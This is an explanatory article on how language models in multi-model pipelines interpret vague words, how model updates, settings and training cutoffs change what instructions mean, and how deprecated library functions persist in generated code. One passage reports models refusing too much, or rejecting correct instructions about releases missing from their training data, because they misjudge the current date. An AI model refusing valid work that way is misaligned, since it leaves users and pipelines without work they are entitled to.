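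The evidence against Llama3-8B is less clear. It often chose different words for the same number, so both steps may have contributed to its error. It put the eleven words in the right order in the first experiment, so it had some grasp of what they mean. The second step of the round trip omitted the reminder that higher numbers mean more likely, so some of the error may come from reversing the scale. A receiving model that only has to decide whether to run a test might not make that mistake.

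For a sender A and a different receiver B, the error on one message would be

|x − g_B(f_A(x))|

where f_A is the word A chooses for x and g_B is the number B assigns to that word. Petridis and colleagues did not test mixed pairs, and good scores for both models don't guarantee a small error between them. Suppose A uses "possible" for 35% and reads it as 35%, while B uses it for 55% and reads it as 55% (invented numbers). Each makes the round trip perfectly on its own, but a message from A to B is off by 20 points.

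The sender's half, choosing a phrase to express a probability, has been tested more thoroughly. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of simulated risk estimates and asked them to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They varied the wording of the instruction, the temperature and the setting, from cancer to restaurant recommendations. GPT-5.4 always picked the same phrase for the same input, and on average its choices were within about 8 points of the midpoints of expert ranges. Seven other models, most of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points.

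Stating the most likely value directly didn't help, so the difficulty lay in choosing the words, not in summarising the estimates. All nine models tended to pick phrases that were too strong, though GPT-5.4's bias was only about 1 point. If a sender does this and the receiver also takes phrases to mean higher probabilities than people would, the two errors add up.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also asked how certain the prediction was, as distinct from how likely the event was. Even GPT-5.4 did poorly on this. The models mostly chose phrases such as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the data, so a receiver would learn very little from them.

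### When a word changes a decision

Suppose the shop's planning model estimates a 20% chance that a new version of the client will break the checkout page. It writes to a release model from another company that the update "is unlikely to break the checkout". The release model has instructions to run a slow set of extra tests if the risk is at least 25%, so it would skip them if it were given the planner's 20% estimate.

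The planner's estimate, its message and the threshold are invented, but Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how seven models that could receive such a message treat "unlikely". In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, they offered each model a choice between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described only by a word. They repeated each choice 256 times and estimated the stated percentage at which the model would pick the two options equally often.

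| Receiver | Measured switching point for "unlikely" | Runs the extra tests at the invented 25% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.3% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | No |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.1% | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.9% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5% | No |

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B would run tests that the planner's estimate didn't require, wasting some time. The other five would skip the tests, as the planner's estimate implies, although three of them have numbers far below 20%. If the threshold were 10%, the planner's estimate would require the tests, but those three would skip them. A mismatch therefore matters only when the threshold falls between the sender's number and the receiver's.

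These switching points measure choices, which can reflect more than the meaning of a word. A model that dislikes unspecified odds would accept a very small stated chance instead, making its number for any word look low. Something like this probably happened with Qwen2.5-7B, which switched at 4.8% for "likely" but 19.9% for "unlikely". The paper describes the order of the words as consistent across models, which is broadly true of the strongest and weakest words, but Qwen2.5-7B reversed these two. The lowest stated chance offered was 5%, so the figures near 2.5% mean only that the model preferred a 5% chance to "unlikely".

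The table is therefore better evidence of how differently models act on a word than of how they would define it. A release model also has to act, but deciding whether to run tests is quite different from choosing a lottery, so its numbers could differ.

### Quantity, degree and length

Evidence on other vague words is much thinner, and little of it compares what different models do with the same instruction.

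Most comparisons of "few", "some" and "many" use pictures. *VAQUUM* (2025) asked models that accept images to judge statements about how many objects a picture contained. Models in the LLaVA family accepted "some" whatever the number, and rarely considered "few" appropriate. Their explicit judgements were also unrelated to the probabilities they assigned to the same statements as text. This is a reason for caution about the probability studies too, because a model's answer about a word's meaning may not predict how it uses the word.

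*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found clear differences between types of model, and "many" and "some" were the hardest words across the languages it tested. Neither study shows how many items two text models would return if a planner asked each for "a few examples". No such comparison seems to have been published, though it would be easy to run.

For words of degree, the closest measurement covers only one model. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, varying the instruction with ten words of degree, including "slightly", "considerably" and "drastically", and recorded the share of time the model assigned to innovation. At temperature 0, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" produced 50% in all 30 runs. "Moderately" produced a median of 45%, less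 than "slightly", while "drastically" and "dramatically" produced 70%. Tabach did not test the instruction without a word of degree, so 50% may be the model's default for any request to increase something.

The current setting often mattered more than the word. When the prompt stated that innovation already took up 5% of the time or less, strong words led to shares about 40 points higher than weak ones. When the stated share was 75%, all ten words raised it to 80%. At 89%, "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any run, while "drastically" usually raised the share to about 91%. Without the current setting, a sender would have difficulty predicting these results, even if the receiver were a copy of itself. Tabach plans to test other models, but these results can't show whether two models would differ. The experiment also has no human baseline, and people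 might treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same too.

Length is the one area where researchers have given many models the same questions, though mostly without a length word such as "brief" in the prompt. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models that are now fairly old. On one set of questions, the reference answers averaged 68 tokens, GPT-4o mini's 123 and Llama-3.1-8B's 540. On another set, about tweets, the averages were 4, 23 and 395. The researchers counted tokens differently for OpenAI's models, so the comparisons are rough, but the difference in counting can't account for gaps this large.

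Not all of the extra text reflects a different idea of a good answer. When two of the researchers marked up 500 responses, they found that about 18% of the text was irrelevant, including repeated patterns. Still, if the planner in the shop example left out "brief", these defaults would determine the length of the note. Explicitly asking for only the minimal answer cut the length of responses by up to 88%.

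An instruction to be brief doesn't specify a length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures how far models overrun on 304 prompts that need only a short answer, and cites earlier work in which models used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. To tell whether a model interprets "concise" loosely or fails to follow the instruction, a researcher could ask each model how many words a "concise" summary should have, then compare that number with the length of the summaries it writes.

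No comparable measurements appear to exist for "urgent", and very few exist for "significant" beyond Tabach's single-model test of "significantly". This matters because pipelines use both words to decide what to pass on, as in "report significant problems" or "forward urgent tickets". "Significant" also has a specialist meaning in statistics, so two models could differ over which sense applies. A basic test would be to give several models the same hundred support tickets, several times each, and ask them to forward the urgent ones. If one model forwarded 10 tickets and another 40, a receiver expecting only emergencies would have four times as many to handle from the second model, even though both had followed the instruction.

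## What changes when the model behind a prompt is updated?

A test of how a model interprets "urgent" covers only the version tested. Providers release new versions every few months, and a new version can differ from the old one for much the same reasons that two companies' models differ. If A is the old version and B the new one, the distance d(P_A, P_B) measures how much the update changes the response to the same instruction.

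### How a pipeline changes when nobody edits it

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. If the shop's program requests its coding model by an alias, the model can change overnight while the program and its prompts stay the same.

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) describes how OpenAI switched the alias gpt-3.5-turbo from a March 2023 snapshot to a June 2023 one and planned to move it to a third. Developers who used the alias could not see the switch. According to an older Anthropic page, *Models overview*, the company typically redirected its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot. In *All models*, Anthropic recommends specific versions for software in production.

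A model's name alone no longer shows whether it is an alias or a fixed version. For example, "claude-opus-5" is a fixed version, though it looks like an alias because the names of Anthropic's models have had no date since the Claude 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the model behind the name will stay the same for as long as the name works. The short names in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, are aliases. Anthropic points each one to the version it recommends for the customer's provider, so two teams that use the same short name may be running different models.

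Choosing a fixed version only postpones the change, because providers eventually switch old models off. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a deprecated model as one that still works but has a retirement date, and a retired model as one for which requests fail. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, and will not retire it before July 24, 2027, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*. Some cloud companies that offer Claude models set their own retirement dates.

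Make, a company whose product connects online services into automated workflows, warned its customers about one such retirement in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. It told them that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date, and suggested replacing Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A customer in a hurry would change only the model's name and keep the old prompt.

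A pipeline set to use one model version may still send some requests to another. Claude Opus 5 has safety classifiers that refuse some requests about cybersecurity, and Anthropic lets builders send refused requests to Claude Opus 4.8 automatically. In a pipeline with this option, an instruction's topic partly determines which version handles it.

Updating the model that writes instructions can matter as much as updating the one that reads them. Claude models can hand parts of a job to subagents, separate agents that work from instructions the main model writes. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Opus 4.7 starts fewer subagents than Opus 4.6, while Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. Updating only the main model may therefore change how much of the job depends on instructions passed between models.

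### What updates did to GPT-3.5

Ma and colleagues ran one of the first studies of how prompts perform across model updates. They asked five versions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023, to label 1,000 public comments and 174 discussions from GitHub as toxic or non-toxic. One prompt put a short instruction before the text, and another put it after. A third described toxicity in detail, and a fourth added two labelled examples to the short instruction.

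The researchers treated every pair of an older and a newer version as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons across the prompts and datasets. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and by more than 5 points in 33. Many of these pairs skip intermediate versions, though. Between consecutive versions, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 comparisons, so an update was about as likely to help a prompt as to hurt it.

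When the gpt-3.5-turbo alias moved from the March to the June snapshot, accuracy on the public comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the short instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the added examples. A developer who had compared the two prompts in March would have picked the short instruction, which was the less accurate one in June.

Some of the changes look like shifts in how the models interpreted "toxic". From text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, accuracy rose by about 12 points on the public comments and fell by about 17 on the GitHub discussions. In the March snapshot that followed, every prompt did worse on the comments and better on the discussions. Only 4% of the comments were toxic, but 43% of the discussions were. A model that applied the word more narrowly would therefore gain accuracy on the comments and lose it on the discussions, and a model that applied it more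 broadly would do the reverse.

Ma and colleagues suggest that a change of training method caused the first swing, which is compatible with a narrower reading. They also found that 90% of the lost correct answers on GitHub involved toxic discussions. However, the prompt that described toxicity in detail showed the same swing there, from 81.0% to 64.4% and back up to 86.8%. If the models had only interpreted an undefined word differently, the description should have reduced the swing, unless it was itself too loose. For example, the description counted comments that "can sound condescending", which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

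Accuracy is also a poor measure for these comments, because a program that labelled them all non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model with any prompt.

Chance doesn't explain most of the individual changes. The researchers estimated a model's uncertainty by running it 20 times on the same text at temperature 0.7. In 63.8% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, they found no uncertainty. Of the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% still turned at least one correct answer into a wrong one.

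*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models and reported large changes on several tasks. Critics objected that part of the change was formatting. The coding test ran each reply directly as a program, so correct code failed once the newer version began to put formatting marks around it. The objection weakens the study as evidence that the models got worse, but a pipeline that ran replies the same way would still have stopped working.

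### The requirements that nobody wrote down

Ma and colleagues measured whether the main task still worked. In their study of omitted requirements, Yang and colleagues looked at what else a developer might want from the output.

The researchers chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected possible requirements from published prompts and used GPT-4o to generate more, based on possible failures and on the outputs of smaller models. Three people then marked the requirements they considered important, and the researchers kept 20 per task that at least one person had marked. A short program or a language model acting as a judge checked whether each output met each requirement. In a sample checked by hand, the model judges' decisions matched people's 95.6% of the time.

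Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and the researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement was stated in some prompts and omitted from others. Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 points on average and by 93.1 points in the worst case.

Models met 41.1% of requirements almost every time even when the prompt omitted them. This share ranged from about 37% for Llama-3.3-70B to 44.7% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. It was 65.2% for requirements taken from developers' own prompts, so many of the instructions developers write make little difference to the model they use.

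An instruction that makes no difference today may still prevent failures after the next model update. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing three snapshots of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and three generations of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In most cases, the rate at which the model met a requirement improved or stayed within 1 point, but it got worse in 22.9% of cases. When the prompt left a requirement out, the rate dropped by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated it.

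A 5.9% risk is small for one omitted requirement, but a typical prompt omits many. If a prompt omits ten and each fails independently, the chance that an update badly damages at least one is 1 − 0.941¹⁰, or about 46%. The chance is about 26% for ten stated requirements, each with a risk of about 3%. Both figures would be lower if requirements of the same kind fail together, as they probably do.

The May and August snapshots of GPT-4o were less than three months apart, yet the August snapshot was 48% less likely to produce "skimmable" output and 14% less likely to mention customer support. Either change could affect the next model in a pipeline. For example, a model that extracts headings and bullet points from product descriptions will find fewer of them, even though nobody has edited the prompt and the descriptions may still be accurate. Developers are also unlikely to have tests for requirements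 that never appeared in the prompt.

The researchers and their annotators chose plausible requirements, but a real developer might not care about some of them. The models are also about two years old. The comparison between stated and omitted requirements is still fairly convincing, because the same requirements appeared in both groups.

### Why a longer list does not solve the problem

Stated requirements survive updates better than unstated ones, but models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt states many. Yang and colleagues tested prompts with one, five, ten and 19 requirements. When a prompt stated only one, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, which means Llama would miss about four of the 19 in a typical output.

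Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim while following other formatting rules. Others failed with no obvious conflict. With longer lists, the rate at which Llama mentioned transport options fell by 63.9 points, and the rate at which GPT-4o used analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points. The researchers attribute these drops to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once. Newer models may handle longer lists better, but the study doesn't cover them.

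An alternative is to state only the requirements that the model would otherwise miss. Let r be a list of zeros and ones, one for each requirement, where 1 means that the prompt states it. The aim is to find

r* = argmax f(r)

Here f(r) is the average rate at which the model meets all the requirements, stated or not. Twenty requirements allow more than a million combinations, so the researchers searched them with a Bayesian optimiser, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next combination.

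They also modified COPRO, an existing program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and tests the results. The standard version uses one overall score for how well the output follows the prompt, while theirs uses the average rate at which the output meets the full set of requirements. They started with prompts that stated 19 requirements and ran them on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Task | Original prompt | Standard COPRO | COPRO with requirement checks | Bayesian choice of requirements |
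|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 75.4% | 80.4% | 84.2% | 77.3% |
| Travel advice | 80.3% | 78.5% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Product descriptions | 83.5% | 86.8% | 91.3% | 92.2% |

The modified COPRO gained 5.8 points over the original prompts, and the Bayesian method gained 3.8. The 4.8% improvement the paper reports is the average of the two. Compared with standard COPRO, the gains were about 3.6 and 1.6 points, and neither method improved travel advice much. The Bayesian method also cut prompt length by nearly half.

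Its prompts may be less durable, however. The method dropped 77.0% of the formatting requirements because models usually meet them by default, but an update can weaken those defaults, as the GPT-4o update did with "skimmable" output. Like a prompt trimmed to the minimum that one model needs, the optimised prompt depends on the default behaviour of the version used to produce it. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the full list of requirements outside the prompt, checking every item when the model changes, and then choosing again which ones to state.

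### Literal and inferred readings in the developers' guides

OpenAI and Anthropic publish prompting guides for their models, and several describe changes in how literally a model takes an instruction. The guides reflect what each developer noticed in its own testing and include no measurements of literalness. Because they are undated, the models' release order is the best indication of how the advice changed.

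OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, which inferred the user's intent more freely, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*. The guide's sample code uses an April 2025 snapshot. If the model does something unexpected, OpenAI says one firm sentence of clarification is almost always enough. OpenAI also reports that adding three reminders, to keep working, use tools and plan, raised the model's score on an internal software repair test by close to 20%. This result shows that the model responds to added instructions, but not whether earlier models would have needed them.

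Anthropic describes a similar change in its own models, warning in its migration guide that those from Claude 4 onwards need explicit direction. According to its *Prompting best practices*, the prompt "Create an analytics dashboard" works better with an added request to include many features and go beyond the basics. Similarly, a user who asks Claude to "suggest some changes" may get suggestions when they wanted it to make the changes.

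Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 interprets instructions more literally than Opus 4.6, particularly when it is set to do less thinking. Opus 4.7 "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another" and does not infer requests the user has not made. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 in the same terms.

Suppose the shop's planner writes "catch timeout errors in the refund function", and the payment function next to it has the same fault. On this account, Opus 4.6 would be more likely to fix both and Opus 4.7 to fix only the first. Neither would have misunderstood the words, but the short instruction worked with Opus 4.6 because that model applied it to the payment function too. With Opus 4.7, the planner would have to name both functions. Anthropic considers the newer behaviour better for carefully tuned prompts and for pipelines that need predictable results, which seems reasonable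 if the sender's instructions are complete.

Claude Opus 5 can go beyond the instructions in one task and follow them literally in another. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, it can add steps that nobody requested or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. But if a code-review prompt asks for only high-severity issues, it may take this literally and report less. Anthropic advises asking for every issue and filtering the results in a separate step.

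If the review model reports two serious faults and omits eight it considers moderate, the next model in the pipeline receives the same message as if the reviewer had found only two. The separate filtering step makes the cut-off visible, but the model that does the filtering must still decide what "high-severity" means.

Anthropic's summary of how Opus 5.5 differs from Opus 5 covers the amount of thinking, progress updates, safety refusals and tools for complex images, but not how literally the model reads instructions. OpenAI's more recent guides also focus on other behavior. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome and leave the method to the model. According to *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra may respond to an unclear request by proposing a next step and waiting for confirmation. There may be nobody to confirm in an automated pipeline, so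 OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them.

### Instructions that outlive their purpose

Developers often add a line to a prompt to correct a model's habit, and the line may stay in the prompt after an update has removed the habit. The guides contain several examples, including some from Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*.

| Line in an older prompt | Newer model | Developer's advice |
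|---|---|---|
| "double-check your answer" | Claude Opus 5 | Delete it, because the model already checks its work |
| A request to check the work | Claude Fable 5 | Make it explicit for long jobs, with regular checks by separate agents |
| A request to check the work | GPT-6.2 | Ask the model to verify that it has finished everything |
| "be concise" | Claude Opus 5 | Ask for brevity explicitly, because replies are longer by default |
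| "be concise" | GPT-6.2 Astra | Reconsider it, because replies are shorter by default |
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Soften it, because the model may now use the tool too often |
| "After every 3 tool calls, summarize progress" | Claude Opus 4.7 | Try deleting it, because the model gives regular updates anyway |

Requests to check work show the problem most clearly. They cause Opus 5 to spend extra tokens on checks that don't improve the result, which Anthropic calls over-verification. Anthropic reports that removing these requests doesn't reduce quality, but it publishes no figures. It still generally advises asking other Claude models to check their work before finishing.

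A team that shares one prompt between Opus 5 and GPT-6.2 therefore has conflicting advice about the same line. The team can keep a separate version of the line for each model. Otherwise, it must decide whether unnecessary checks on Opus 5 or missed errors on GPT-6.2 would be worse.

"Be concise" can mean meeting a fixed standard of brevity or writing less than usual, and the difference can matter after an update. Suppose an old model wrote 300 words by default and 150 when told to be concise, and its replacement writes 150 by default (invented numbers). If the new model applies a fixed standard, it will still write 150 words and the instruction will have no effect. If it tries to write less than usual, it might write 75 and leave out something the next model needs. Tabach found a similar dependence on the starting point in an experiment with degree words in a single Claude model. A target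 length in words avoids the ambiguity, and Anthropic suggests one for Opus 5 as an alternative to a general request for brevity.

According to Anthropic, skills (reusable sets of instructions) written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. A line asking the model to write out its internal reasoning can also trigger a refusal. If the builder has set up a fallback, Opus 4.8 then handles the request, so one line left over from an old prompt can change which model responds.

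These examples mix changes in interpretation with changes in default behaviour. Opus 5 may interpret "double-check" exactly as Opus 4.8 did and differ only in how much it checks without the instruction. A researcher could separate the two by running both versions with and without the instruction and comparing how much checking it adds to each. If it adds the same amount to both, the update changed the default and not the response to the instruction. Anthropic recommends that builders retest model-specific techniques before using them on another model, but neither company has published this comparison.

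### Settings that change how a model carries out an instruction

A request to a model includes settings as well as a prompt. An update can change what a setting does or remove it, and the effects are easy to mistake for a change in how the model interprets the prompt.

One such setting is "effort", which controls how much a Claude model thinks and works on a task. The amount of work behind each level name, such as "low", "medium" or "high", changed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. The default level also changes between versions. A request that doesn't specify a level runs at "high" on Opus 5 and at "medium" on Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's comparison of its models.

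The effort setting affects how far a model goes beyond the wording of a prompt. At the low and medium levels, Opus 4.7 does only what the user asked, while Opus 4.6 was less strict. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends the "xhigh" level, one step above "high". For Opus 5, Anthropic recommends starting at "high" and using lower levels wherever quality holds up. A builder who keeps the "xhigh" setting when moving to Opus 5 may pay for more work than the task needs. Lowering effort doesn't reliably shorten Opus 5's replies, so builders have to control length through the prompt.

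An update can change whether a model thinks by default, where thinking is the text a model produces for itself before answering. If a request doesn't specify the thinking setting, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 answer without thinking, while Opus 5 thinks first. Anthropic made the same change between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. The limit on output length covers both the thinking and the reply, so a limit that was more than enough for the old model may cut off the new model's answer.

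That limit may also hold less text after an update, because starting with Opus 4.7, Anthropic's newer tokenizer can produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. A limit of 1,000 tokens may hold only as much text as 741 tokens did before. If the limit cuts off a planner's list of steps, the coder may treat the shortened list as complete.

Builders can turn thinking off on Opus 5, except at the two highest effort levels, but this can cause a different failure. The model occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text. The tool never runs and the turn ends normally, so the rest of the pipeline receives no error. For example, the shop's coding model might be told to look up the current release of the client and write the lookup into its reply instead. It may appear to have ignored the instruction, although it tried to follow it and only got the form of the call wrong. Anthropic recommends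 leaving thinking on at low effort, which it says performs better at a similar cost for most tasks.

Some updates also remove control over temperature. Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting when they move to GPT-6.2. A pipeline that used temperature 0 to reduce variation can no longer do so after these updates. This also makes updates harder to study, because researchers can't run the old and new versions at the same low temperature.

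Claude models from the 4.6 generation onwards also reject prefilled replies, in which the developer writes the opening words and the model continues from them. Developers used these to skip introductions or force a format. Anthropic offers a feature that makes the output follow a fixed structure, and to skip introductions it suggests an instruction to respond directly "without preamble". Unlike a prefilled opening, this instruction requires the model to judge what counts as preamble.

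Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's main programming interface moves the contents of its separate instructions field to after the rest of the input. With GPT-4.1, OpenAI had found that instructions given only once in a long prompt worked better above the supporting material than below it.

In Ma and colleagues' experiment on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, moving the same short instruction from before the text to after it lowered accuracy on the public comments from 68.8% to 51.8% and raised it on the GitHub discussions from 63.8% to 79.3%. The effect could be far smaller on GPT-6.2, which is much newer and which OpenAI may have trained for the new order. Developers who want their instructions to come first can put them in a message at the start of the input, as OpenAI recommends for instructions that stay the same between requests.

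## How does a training cutoff change what an instruction refers to?

A fixed model version's training data stays the same while the software it works with keeps changing. If the shop's planner writes "update the client to the current version", which version that means depends on the date.

All the experiments below test one model at a time. They show how out of date a model's reading of an instruction can be, but the likely gap between two models' readings has to be inferred from those results.

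### Words that depend on a date

"The latest version" refers to the newest release on the day the instruction is given, but a model that can't look up releases can only draw on those that existed by its training cutoff. In an invented example, a software client reached version 5.4 in mid-2024, 5.9 in mid-2025 and 6.2 this month. A planner trained on data up to mid-2025 could write "latest" to refer to 5.9, and a coder whose data ends in mid-2024 could install 5.4, when the user wants 6.2.

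"Current" can work the same way, or it can mean the version the project already uses. "Recent" needs a starting date and a length of time, and two models could differ on either. "The standard method" doesn't mention time, but it refers to what most people do, and it can take years for a new method to appear in more writing than the old one. A model could therefore have read about the new method and still treat the old one as standard.

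### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date for a model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) compares this date with what it calls the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches the model. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted each version. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was the month whose versions it predicted best.

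RedPajama, an open model, had a 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data but best matched the versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its data were versions from before 2023. Many came from web crawls, which pick up old copies of pages along with new ones. The filters developers use to delete duplicates miss copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers, so an old version can appear many times in the data and the newest only once.

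Pythia, another open model, matched Wikipedia as of March 2020, the date of the copy its developers had included three times in the training data. A second version, trained without the repeats, matched an earlier date.

The effective cutoff also depends on the source. For New York Times articles, which accumulate rather than replace each other, the effective cutoffs of the models Cheng and colleagues tested matched the stated ones. Software documentation is more like Wikipedia, because each release changes some pages and old copies stay online. A model could plausibly be up to date on the news and years behind on a software library.

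These models are old, but the pattern also appears in some later ones. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to five newer models, all with data up to December 2023. Llama 3.1 8B best matched Wikipedia as of May 2019, and OLMo 2 7B as of September 2018.

They also tried a different measure, which gave much later dates. They started a sentence with "In 2019 there", varied the year, and checked whether the model was more likely to continue with a past-tense verb or with a present or future one. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present or future is more likely. Across 13 models, this year was on average 0.85 years from the stated cutoff, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method.

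van Adrichem and colleagues treat the larger gap as an error in estimating the cutoff. But both measures could be right about different things, since a model can learn verb tenses from all its text and still have seen mostly old copies of particular pages. For an instruction about a library, the age of those pages probably matters more.

### What year a model takes it to be

Researchers can also ask a model directly what year it is. OLMo 2's answer came mostly from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, its two sizes gave average answers between 2011 and 2016, with low confidence. Afterwards, both answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When researchers moved every year in that data forward by 200, the smaller model answered 2223.

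The easiest remedy is to state the year in the prompt, but this only partly works. The researchers took a small OLMo 2 model, fine-tuned with the year in its standing instructions, and gave it each year from 1900 to 2250, 351 in all. It repeated the stated year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses implied that year in only 1.7% of cases.

Other models also gave the stated year more often than they used verb tenses that matched it. Qwen3.5-9B always gave the stated year, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.1% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 100% and 53.3%. Gemma 3 27B's rates were both low, at 29.6% and 25.6%.

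Most of these years are far from the present, so the test is harsher than telling a model trained on data up to 2025 that it is now 2026. When the prompt gave 2029, the small OLMo model's verb tenses shifted to 2029, but that may have been luck, because they shifted to 2030 when the prompt gave 2058. Choosing a verb tense is also very different from choosing a library version, and the study didn't test whether a stated date changes how a model interprets "latest". Even if it does, a coder can't infer from the date October 2026 that version 6.2 exists.

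A wrong date can also lead a model to dispute what it is told. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 accounts by Willison and Karpathy when discussing models that refuse too much because they misjudge their cutoff date, but they don't measure how often this happens. In a pipeline, a receiving model might reject a correct instruction because it names a release that isn't in the model's training data, and there may be no person present to correct the model.

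### Why models prefer replaced functions

These errors are easier to measure with software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse, because researchers can run the resulting program and see whether it fails. A library's API, or application programming interface, consists of the parts that other programs can call, with their names, inputs and outputs. When developers want to replace a function, they usually deprecate it first, which means it keeps working for a while but comes with a warning that names the replacement. A later release removes it.

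The old function remains in many public programs, and many of those end up in training data. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, found 9,022 functions in public Python code that still used one of 145 deprecated interfaces, and 19,103 that used the replacements. They cut each function off just before the line that used the interface and asked seven models to continue.

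The models picked either the deprecated interface or the new one in only 9% to 23% of cases, since a program can usually continue in many ways. Among those cases, they picked the deprecated one 25% to 37% of the time. That rate rose to 70% to 90% when the surrounding code came from a program that used the deprecated interface, and fell to 9% to 18% when it came from one that used the new interface.

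These models are now very old, and newer ones will have seen more examples of the replacements. The surrounding code still matters in pipelines, because a coding model usually receives existing files along with its instruction. If those files follow old conventions, they may make the model more likely to use the old function, even when its training data also contains the replacement.

### A function that changed its name and its inputs

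PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, provides a real example. Suppose the shop's planner wants to predict delivery times from 100 past orders. X is a table with three facts about each order, and y is a column of delivery times. The method of least squares finds the weights w that minimise

‖Xw − y‖²

In August 2019, PyTorch 1.2 deprecated torch.gels in favour of torch.lstsq. In June 2021, version 1.9 deprecated torch.lstsq in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq, and current versions no longer run torch.lstsq.

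The 2021 change moved the function and reversed the order of its inputs. The old function takes y before X, and the new one takes X before y. Wang, Huang and colleagues mistakenly give this change as an example of a move that didn't alter how programmers use a function. The invented replies below show how a coder trained before June 2021 might respond to three messages.

| Planner's message | Coder's line | Result in current PyTorch |
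|---|---|---|
| "Fit the weights by the standard method" | `torch.lstsq(y, X)` | Stops with an error |
| "Fit the weights with torch.linalg.lstsq" | `torch.linalg.lstsq(y, X)[0]` | Runs, but tries to predict the facts about each order from its delivery time |
| The same, with the function's documentation | `torch.linalg.lstsq(X, y)[0]` | Runs and returns the right weights |

The second message causes the most trouble. The planner names the right function, but the coder gives it the inputs in the old order. The program produces three numbers, as expected, but they are wrong. A pipeline that only checks whether the code runs would accept them.

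Current models have probably seen plenty of code that uses torch.linalg.lstsq, but libraries keep making changes like this. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes that Python libraries had made after December 2023. They asked eleven models with earlier cutoffs to write an example of each. One prompt gave only a short description, such as a note that numpy.histogram should replace scipy.histogram, which had been removed. Another added the full documentation.

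With the description alone, the models attempted the change in 74.64% of cases on average, and 42.55% of those attempts ran. Documentation raised these figures to 92.87% and 66.36%. If programs that ignored the change count as failures, 34% of all programs succeeded with the description and 58% with the documentation, based on the study's raw counts.

Asking the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the total to 67%. GPT-4o mini, the best model in the test, went from 57% with the description to 72% with documentation and 80% with reasoning and checking.

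Documentation sometimes made results worse. On the 128 changes to existing functions, such as a renamed input, GPT-4o mini produced 94 working programs from the description and 87 with documentation. CodeLlama-13B's total fell from 44 to 17. Ashik and colleagues found these changes the hardest overall and suggest that small changes to a familiar function conflict most strongly with what a model has learned.

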